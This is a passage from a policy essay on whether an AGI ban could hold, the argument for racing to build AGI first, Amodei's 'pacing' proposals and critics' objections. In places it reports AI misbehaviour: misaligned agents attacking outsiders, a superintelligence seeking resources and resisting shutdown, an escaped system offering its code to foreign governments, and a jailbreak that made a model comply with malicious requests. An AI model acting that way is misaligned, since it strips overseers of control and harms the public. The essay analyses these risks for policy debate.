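A rival state could refuse to join a ban, or leave it, and build AGI openly. It would need the chips, engineers and money, and it would have to expect to gain more than it lost through sanctions. Other countries would also have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that only the United States and China are in the race, and that even Europe as a whole doesn't matter. If that is right, open defection depends mostly on two governments. If either refuses a ban, AGI may well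 arrive on schedule, whether or not small private groups could build it too.

If both agreed, the remaining candidates would be much weaker. In a forum debate called *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, one commenter predicted that researchers who thought the ban was stupid would all move to "the one random country that didn't ratify the treaty". They could take their ideas with them, but they would still need chips, and members of a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would refuse to sell them any.

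A secret AGI project in a country that had signed a ban would need hidden hardware, staff who kept quiet for years, and enough speed to produce AGI before anyone noticed. Cheating by a government is a more serious worry than cheating by a company, because a government can fund the project, order secrecy and obstruct inspectors. Goertzel and Pitt thought such a project would be much harder to find than a nuclear program, since other countries can detect a bomb test from a distance. Joy thought the difficulty depended on how closely the forbidden work resembled permitted work, and in AI the resemblance is very close.

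Even if nobody found it, a secret project would be hampered because its managers couldn't recruit openly, publish or order chips in bulk without attracting attention. Kurzweil's claim that underground work would continue unimpeded is therefore too strong, at least for a technology that needs this much equipment. Goertzel and Pitt said only that a widely violated ban would slow AGI down "somewhat". Secrecy would also make the project more dangerous, as another commenter in the forum debate pointed out, because fewer outsiders could notice that some innocent-looking part of the plan was going to destroy the world.

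Diffusion would be the hardest problem for any treaty. If the cost of building AGI fell far enough, small groups could build it without any government's help, and there might be too many of them to police. For this to happen soon, the cost would have to fall enormously despite a ban.

McGinnis could reasonably assume something like this in 2010, when institutions no richer than colleges did AI research. Borretti says that companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly, and that the few people who know how to do it keep moving between the same firms. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" The argument counts only two frontier companies, omitting Google DeepMind, but it would work just as well with three or five.

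In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel accepts that if the first AGI needs a giant supercomputer, governments could in principle monitor and limit it, but he doubts it will need one. His own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and his team designed it to run on ordinary computers around the world. If it led to AGI, inspectors would have no large installation to inspect. It hasn't so far, and most unusual approaches to AI have disappointed their supporters. But a treaty that only counted chips could fail if one of them succeeded.

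Goertzel also says that new AI capabilities reach everyone else within months, whoever is in the lead. That may be true of the current race, but it is a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. Followers move quickly partly because the leaders have already shown them what works. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to find the next step themselves, and nobody knows how long that would take.

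### Why "eventually" does not mean "soon"

Borretti objects mainly to the word "inevitable" because it sets no time limit. Almost anything might happen over a million years, including human extinction, but that is no reason to cause extinction today. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the claim, so that someone might call AGI "5-inevitable". A ban that eventually fails can then still be worth having if it delays AGI for long enough.

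Vinge may turn out to be right about his predicted date of 2030, but that would not show that he was right about bans, because no government has tried one.

The choice between delay and nothing can be written down simply, leaving aside the deaths that waiting itself would cause. Let r₀ be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, q the chance that a ban eventually fails, and r₁ the chance of catastrophe if it does fail. If a ban that holds removes the risk completely, then passing one makes the world safer whenever

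q × r₁ < r₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from AGI is 20 percent without a ban, zero if a ban succeeds, and 30 percent if it fails, because less careful people would then build AGI. The ban is worth trying if its chance of failing is below two-thirds. To someone who is sure that AGI is inevitable, that chance is 100 percent, and the ban looks like a mistake. But if the risk after a failed ban were only 10 percent, because researchers had used the extra years to make progress on alignment, the ban would halve the risk even though it was certain to fail. To show that a ban is pointless, one therefore has to argue both that AGI is inevitable and that AGI built after a failed ban would be at least as dangerous as AGI built now.

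Goertzel and Pitt argued that a failed ban could be far riskier than no ban, because it would move the work from cooperative developed countries to rogue nations that care less about ethics. They also thought that waiting would itself make AGI more dangerous. As computers and programming tools improve, the same ideas would lead to faster progress, leaving researchers less time to react. They concluded that serious work on AGI should start as soon as possible, while progress was still slow.

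A similar objection in the forum debate is called hardware overhang. If a ban stopped AGI research but chips kept getting better, whoever broke the ban would have a lot of unused computing power available. This is a good argument against a ban on research alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that also limits the number and quality of chips, as Scher and colleagues' would. The advice to start early also made more sense in 2012, when Goertzel and Pitt saw no danger that AGI would outpace the study of its ethics, than it does now that the head of Anthropic is asking for more time.

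A delay can still be badly timed. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe wants people to consider not building AGI until they are confident it is safe, but in 2025 Sharpe opposed an immediate pause. Drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, Sharpe argued that a pause does more good close to AGI, and that a pause that solved nothing would make people less willing to try again. It would also need nearly every developer to take part. Sharpe would rather have governments agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause. However, Sharpe also notes that if everyone else stopped just before reaching AGI, a developer who cheated would have less work left to do to build it.

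### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Sharpe calls the assumption that coordination is impossible "self-fulfilling". For example, two governments might each prefer a world without AGI but build it if they expected the other to. If they trusted each other, a ban would hold. But if their advisers told them that the other side was bound to cheat, both would start secret programs, and the advisers' prediction would come true.

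A believer in inevitability can reply that suspicion between governments doesn't come from essays about AI. A commenter in the forum debate thought every government would believe the others were cheating, and would probably be right. The commenter added that a government has a reason to hurry even if it thinks its rivals are honest, because it can overtake and dominate them. If so, each government would build AGI whatever it expected the others to do, and more optimistic advisers would change nothing.

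Sharpe's point holds well for governments that would build AGI out of fear, but poorly for those that want AGI for its own sake. Which description fits the United States and China depends on what they think they would gain by breaking a ban. The point also doesn't address diffusion, because a small group working in a garage has little reason to care whether governments trust each other.

Sharpe concedes that a country that holds back alone often just falls behind. If Goertzel and Pitt are right about failed bans, a government that wrongly expects everyone to comply could make things worse. A treaty that takes effect only once the main rivals have joined would reduce this danger, though any one of them could block it.

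Vinge's claim that governments would keep pursuing the technology even in deadly fear has a more basic problem. He thought that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, so it is hard to see what competitive advantage a government would get from building one. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, makes a related point in a passage that Sharpe quotes. If AGI is very likely to destroy the world, she writes, it is "the pinnacle of shittiness" as a technology, and opposing it is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. Governments would not need a treaty to stop their rivals from using something so harmful to the user.

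Vinge's best answer is that the advantage comes from "every advance in automation", not just the last one. Each step towards superintelligence is useful to whoever takes it, and nobody can be sure which step will be fatal. This is much more believable than a government knowingly building something it expects to kill everyone. Many supporters of a ban would agree, which is why they want to stop well before superintelligence. But stopping that early would require governments to give up some AI that is useful and possibly safe, which would tempt them to cheat.

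### Inevitability as an excuse

If AGI is coming anyway, nobody in particular is to blame for building it. The futurist Jamais Cascio noticed this tendency early, complaining in *Open the Future* (2004) that talk of the singularity stressed people's "utter impotence" in the face of technological change. Borretti thinks the belief that AGI is inevitable now distorts the thinking of several groups. Executives conclude that they had better build superintelligence first, and security officials conclude that they had better beat China. AI safety researchers look for a way to make superintelligence go well and may never seriously ask what they should do if there isn't one.

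Some people who make this argument stand to gain from it. Goertzel and Pitt were building their own AGI system, OpenCog, when they wrote that governments couldn't ban AGI and that it would be safer to develop it sooner. In a later essay, Goertzel concludes that the safest route to AGI is the kind of system his team is building. He openly acknowledges his personal stake.

None of this makes the claim false. Vinge, who had no AGI company to defend, reached the same conclusion as people who had one. Similarly, an engineer who says "if I quit, someone else will do my job" is often right.

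Everyone stopping could make a difference even if one engineer's resignation would not, and a law is meant to bind all the competitors at once. An executive who keeps building only because others would carry on without them therefore has a reason to support such a law. To oppose it, they would need to believe that the law would fail and that its failure would leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

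## The case that the right builder must get there first

Many of the people who went on to build or fund AI believed that AGI was inevitable and that some builders would be far more dangerous than others, so they argued that a safer builder should get there first. Nearly everyone who makes this argument belongs to the side they want to win, and they have disagreed about which builders are dangerous. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. By 2024 a commission set up by Congress was worried about China, and Anthropic now writes about democracies and authoritarian states.

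### One company rather than another

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and he asked whether it should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff earned something like startup pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and a larger compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, include the email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

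Altman didn't explain why Google would be a worse builder than anyone else, but Musk needed little persuading. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He said DeepMind's philosophy was "one mind to rule the world".

Altman and Musk also discussed asking for regulation. In June 2015 Altman proposed holding back a letter on the subject until their lab was under way, and then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all", as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows.

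The founders of OpenAI soon suspected one another of what they had feared from Google. Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI, and in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, reminded him of his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever argued that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Internal Tech Emails gives this date and attributes the quoted line to Sutskever, though some reports have credited it to Musk. Musk left in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By then, Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune, Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would share human interests.

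Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The argument that a safer company should lead has thus helped create at least three companies at or near the front. Each set of founders may have been right about the people they left, but the argument gives every new group a reason to start building without giving existing ones a reason to stop.

Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists is more complicated than Altman's email. In his November essay, Amodei writes that a company could lower the risk from all AI, including its competitors', by building carefully and succeeding commercially. Other companies could copy its published safety methods, and would have to match its good practices to keep their staff. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become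 more interested in that practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

On this account, Anthropic doesn't need to be first, although Amodei thinks its example has more influence when it is. His stronger claim, that the wrong party must not get there first, applies only to authoritarian states.

There is some evidence that companies will pay for caution. Amodei has said that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models (*Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks*, Observer, 2026). OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks, a decision Rodriguez calls expensive and admirable in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). But Rodriguez also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't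 tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Under a rule like that, even a careful company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do.

The evidence that good practices spread is weaker because most of it is Amodei's own testimony. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think will help them get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to researchers.

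The programmer Jeremy Howard made a more basic criticism in June 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Howard proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should be free to, so that the frontier would stay where it was and power would spread. Howard wrote that Anthropic had done the opposite by using its best model for such research while restricting others. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down and offered the proposal only as a test of people who say they do. The proposal wouldn't hold the frontier still for long, since the companies behind could use the best model to overtake its maker. But it shows that a company can sincerely want to slow the field and still choose a way that keeps itself in front.

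### One country rather than another

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to nations. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he wrote that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and superintelligence would follow soon after. He compared a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when a modern army destroyed a large but outdated one in weeks. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Before then, he wanted AI companies to secure their research properly, because China could otherwise steal any lead they had. Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which would profit if other people came to share his expectations.

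That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, first on its list, that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had used the same comparison for a nonprofit meant to keep AGI away from Google. The commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies under defense procurement rules. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

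Trump made the national version of the argument in Ireland in September 2026, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter." Aditya Sinha, an Indian policy analyst, quotes both remarks in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He points out that they set the value of winning as high as possible, which makes it hard for any agreement to be worth signing.

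Trump has sometimes weighed other interests against winning the AI race. He has kept export controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China somewhat older ones, such as Nvidia's H200, and has held off on some tougher measures against smuggling. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* gives part of the reason. China controls rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centers depend on many Chinese components. A president who literally believed that the winner of the AI race would win everything would presumably accept shortages of these supplies. Trump appears to treat AI as one very important interest among several, which makes bargaining with him over AI more plausible than his slogan suggests.

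### Democracies rather than autocracies

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the case in terms of political systems, describing two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, its AI models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies write the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's government uses them to spy, to repress its own people and to arm itself.

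The most distinctive argument concerns repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch, report on and arrest everyone else, and those people can refuse or change sides. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of this work with no risk of desertion. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

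Anthropic illustrates the military argument with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. It adds that a military can deploy a new software capability in weeks, whereas a new aircraft takes years.

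Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government center found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. These are real differences in protection against misuse, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, since a model that refuses to help build a bomb could still have goals its makers didn't intend.

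Unlike Trump, Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line. This makes its argument less dependent on any single moment, but also less urgent in one respect, because a country that falls behind can catch up.

The word "democracies" also covers fewer countries than it seems to. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, every leading AI company is American. Other democracies would benefit from American technology but have no say in building it. Sinha, who considers India to be in third place, notes that for a country in that position, each measure that slows China would slow everyone else too.

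Anthropic has a commercial interest in this as well as a political view. It wants the government to act against Chinese companies that copy its models by distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. According to NDTV, Chinese companies offer models not far behind the American ones, often at a fraction of the price, and could take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has asked for strict controls for some time. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States risked losing AI infrastructure overseas as it had lost much of its chip manufacturing, where he put the American share at 12 percent, down from 40 percent in 1990 (Clark, 2025). The controls would help Anthropic's business whether or not they made the world safer, but the commercial benefit doesn't count against them if they would do both.

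### Why a lead might matter so much

The best defenders of racing to build AGI combine three claims, about power, permanence and safety. The fact that China's government is authoritarian is not enough on its own to justify running a serious risk.

The claim about power is that AGI could give its holder a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, which Bostrom's 2014 book introduced as a "decisive strategic advantage". A lead of a few months matters little in most technologies, but recursive self-improvement could widen it quickly. Anthropic argues that computing power also widens a lead, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Advanced AI might then speed up research on chips, materials and biotechnology, and the country that had it would pull ahead in those fields too. Aschenbrenner thought that even nuclear weapons might not protect the loser,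 since a superintelligence could find ways to locate submarines and destroy missiles before launch.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what the lead is in. A country could have the best model for mathematics and still be behind in robots, factories or energy. A new model doesn't put drones into a war unless somebody makes the parts, trains the crews and moves everything to where the fighting is. A decisive advantage would have to defeat the other side's countermeasures, work at scale, and last beyond the next model release. Bauschard argues that Amodei asserts more of this than he demonstrates.

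That is a fair criticism of most public statements about the race, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would relax the limits Bauschard lists. If it designed the factories and ran the robots, industrial capacity might stop being a separate obstacle. Nobody has tested this, and it depends heavily on how fast machines could improve the physical world. The case for a decisive advantage is therefore strongest for a large lead in superintelligence and weak for a lead of a few months in systems like today's.

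Proponents argue that an authoritarian victory might never end. Past dictatorships fell when they lost wars, when a leader died without an obvious successor, or when soldiers would no longer fire on crowds. A government with obedient machines and no serious rivals might face none of these threats. If so, later generations could not recover from losing the race, and the loss might belong in the same category as extinction. This is the strongest reason for someone to accept a real risk of catastrophe to build AGI first.

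But the machinery would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because an American president or the head of a company could also use it to escape dependence on other people. Amodei has acknowledged this. According to The Decoder, he treated the state in a June 2026 policy essay as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI tyranny. Anyone who makes the permanence argument has to show both that authoritarian institutions would abuse such a technology and that democratic ones would survive controlling it.

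Supporters argue that a careful developer could use its lead to work on safety. A developer 18 months ahead could stop for a year to study its model and still be first, but a developer two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024 and considered a neck-and-neck race one of the most dangerous situations. Anthropic agrees, and adds that governments in a close race would be afraid to regulate. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also recommended extending the American lead, both to buy time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

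All this assumes that AI built with the time saved would be controllable, which many critics deny. It also assumes that the leader would stop. Several competing American companies share any lead over China, and they are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic spent a year on safety, China might still be behind, but OpenAI or Google would probably be ahead. No company can use the country's lead on its own, so the companies would need some agreement among themselves. In his two essays on pacing, Amodei mainly tries to design one.

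### How Amodei came to ask for a slowdown

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He suggested that restricting chip sales to China could give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully. But he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all.

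Employees in his own industry spoke up before he publicly changed his mind. Their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Noahpinion. Many readers wondered how pacing differed from pausing. Daniel Eth, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car, or at least not one that nobody could turn off. Another person in the discussion liked the idea but admitted not knowing how to measure the speed limit.

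Amodei used the employees' phrase for his essay that September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are capable enough to be worth studying. He had also become more frightened. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

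### What the plan contains

The plan starts with each frontier company letting outside evaluators work inside it permanently. They would have desks, badges, laptops and most of the access that the company's own risk staff have, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine the finished models and how the company trains them, check whether it kept its promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI soon followed.

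Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside large banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas these evaluators would enter at the company's invitation and under its contract, and the company could redact some of what they wrote. Mowshowitz reports that they have also received less access than promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even so, having some outside evaluators is better than having none, and the companies could not credibly agree to limits that nobody could check.

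The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to permit such agreements. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported his essay within days. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that Hassabis connected the essay with his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. None of them said how much slower they would go, so their endorsements did not commit them to any specific slowdown.

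The last step, an agreement with authoritarian governments and above all China, has four levels:

- a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons
- tests of powerful models before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks
- an agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify

Each level would require more trust than the one before. That order makes sense because the two governments could agree on bioweapons while still disagreeing about nearly everything else. But the first two levels would do little to slow AI development, and the speed limit matters most to Amodei's argument. He offers the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, as a model. Sinha replies that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data center where an AI is training its successor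 looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

### Making AI wait before it builds the next AI

The November essay proposes writing part of the plan into law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit their models to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. The most original proposal, on recursive self-improvement, would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one.

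The wait is meant to keep people involved. Noahpinion reports that on one AI safety research problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23 percent. If each generation of models does more of the work on the next, a company might soon train several generations before anyone has properly examined the first. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A government agency could extend the wait.

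Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

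Many people thought fourteen days was very little. Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and assumed that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and he still thinks the driver should stop.

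Häggström supposes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a truly dangerous level. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Under the legal proposal, six waits of 60 to 90 days come to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The legal proposal could therefore make a substantial difference even if Anthropic's rule makes almost none. Both totals are upper limits, because the company's engineers could keep improving the next model during each wait with the help of the previous one. A company might also respond by making fewer, larger jumps between models, which would reduce the number of waits and leave more to discover after each jump.

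### Slowing down and pulling ahead

Amodei wants American companies to go more slowly, but he also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Slowing down usually shrinks a lead, and Sinha considers this tension unresolved.

Amodei's answer is that the lead is what pays for the slowdown. He says democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, as Bauschard explains, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. This can be worked out with a simple model. Let L be the American lead, measured in months of progress at full speed. Let s be the speed at which the Americans choose to go and c the speed at which China goes, both as fractions of full speed. If c is greater than s, China catches up after L / (c − s) months. By then the slowdown has delayed American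 progress by

L × (1 − s) / (c − s)

months. If China goes at full speed, c is 1 and the delay is exactly L, however gently or sharply the Americans brake. That is Amodei's rule. In his November essay he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. So if China didn't slow down, the United States could not gain the year or two he wants without giving up first place.

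Export controls change the result by lowering c, China's speed. Suppose the lead is 9 months and the Americans go at half speed. If China goes at full speed, they gain 9 months before it catches up. If a chip shortage held China to three-quarters speed, they would gain 18 months. If it held China to half speed, China would never catch up. So the two parts of the plan fit together, provided the controls work. Chinese companies might also slow down if there were fewer new American models to copy.

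By Amodei's own estimates, the lead he hopes to build would arrive after the danger that made him want to slow down. He has argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express, but he put the danger 6 to 12 months away. If he is right about the danger, the plan would at first have to rely on the lead that already exists, and on American companies agreeing to use it to slow down.

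Chip controls could also make China less willing to cooperate. Sinha, drawing on a mathematical model of a two-country race, argues that a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. He complains that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about accidents. Amodei thinks a large lead gives the United States leverage, but Bauschard thinks it could make China believe its chance to act is running out.

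Mowshowitz accepts the leverage argument and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei endorses. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now. He wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if China and everyone else joined it. Amodei has not made this clear. He objects to a pause partly because autocracies might get ahead, but also because AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. If the last two reasons are enough by themselves, China matters less to his position than it appears to.

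### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the September essay within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that they expect it to bankrupt their competitors instead. Rules that a rich company can easily afford may keep smaller ones out. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Karpf objects to Amodei being the one to set the pace, partly because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares amid talk of a $30 trillion market.

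*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since listed and that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the November proposals. This suggests that investors didn't expect the proposals to hurt the company much. The rise is poor evidence of Amodei's motives, though, and Anthropic did accept a delay to its next model. Sinha also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company has captured its regulator.

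David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, replied more specifically. According to Sinha, he said that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down and that the law already makes companies pay for damage done by misaligned AI. He also said that METR, the organization Amodei proposes as an evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

Sacks is right that either company could slow down tomorrow, and Anthropic has done so a little. But a company that slows alone loses customers and researchers to the others, and companies that agreed to slow together might be breaking the law. The remark about METR identifies a real weakness in having companies choose their own evaluators. Government examiners would be one solution, though Sacks's own administration favors letting companies police themselves. His argument about liability works best for harms a company can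 afford to pay for. The OpenAI agents attacked outsiders who had never agreed to take part, and those victims could sue, but nobody could collect damages after losing control of a superintelligence. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the part of the plan that Trump agreed with. It wrote that Amodei was trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American hegemony and exclude China from governing AI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper's owners obviously want China to be able to buy chips, but the charge about technological barriers is accurate, since Amodei openly wants to deny China those chips to keep it behind. The charge of exclusion is less fair, because he also proposes an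 agreement that China would help negotiate.

Some American critics have made a similar complaint. Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, and quotes his remark to CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Amodei would probably answer that he wants to negotiate from strength. But he has not explained why the Chinese government would accept limits on its AI from a country that was also working to keep China 12 to 24 months behind.

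## The objection that what is built matters more than who builds it

A builder gains nothing by being first to AGI if it then loses control of it. If Anthropic and a reckless rival each built an AGI it couldn't control, the difference between their values would not matter. Some critics of the race think nobody could control a superintelligence made with present methods. Others think somebody might, but that racing makes it less likely.

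### If nobody could control it

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the stronger view that everyone would die no matter who built superintelligent AI, hence the "anyone" in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that a company can pass its good values to a model only through training, which is a crude method. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that training rewards a model for what it does, while the reasons for its behavior remain largely unknown. Many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training, so developers may not discover which one they have created until the model is used in a new setting. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy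 in them.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could be deadly without hating anyone. It would have a reason to take resources and resist being shut down, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a machine can't pursue its goals once it is switched off. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to generate electricity, with no malice towards the ants. They think people trying to control such a machine would be like small children trying to control an adult.

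None of this depends on the builder's nationality or motives, and rivalry between builders might even help the machine. Rendall and colleagues mention the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped system could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the argument has to hold for every builder, including one that takes precautions nobody has thought of yet. Rendall and colleagues share the worry but are less certain. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

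The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare still turned out to be a real danger. That is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but if people are so bad at imagining superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares should also be less sure of what it would do.

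### What a race does to safety

The more moderate objection doesn't assume that doom is nearly certain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival with this advantage would be a grave threat, and that the rival is likely to race. They argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for a country that cared only about itself and expected to win.

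A race would give researchers less time to study each model. If it doubled the speed of development, they would have half as long with each model before a new one replaced it. They would therefore know less about safety at every stage, including the stage at which mistakes became fatal.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety research also depends on progress, because stronger models are more useful to study and can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this reply seriously. But a company in a close race has a strong incentive to use its people and its AI to make models more capable, and stronger models won't help safety much if hardly anyone uses them for safety research.

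Racing also makes it harder for developers to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between the level of capability a developer can handle safely and the level its models have reached. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a developer's models are about to exceed the safe level. The warning is valuable to a developer that can stop, but one that feels it can't will only learn that it is in danger.

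Governments would have less time as well. Legislatures and treaty negotiators work slowly, and nobody can speed them up at will. Racing also encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from judging the risks and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

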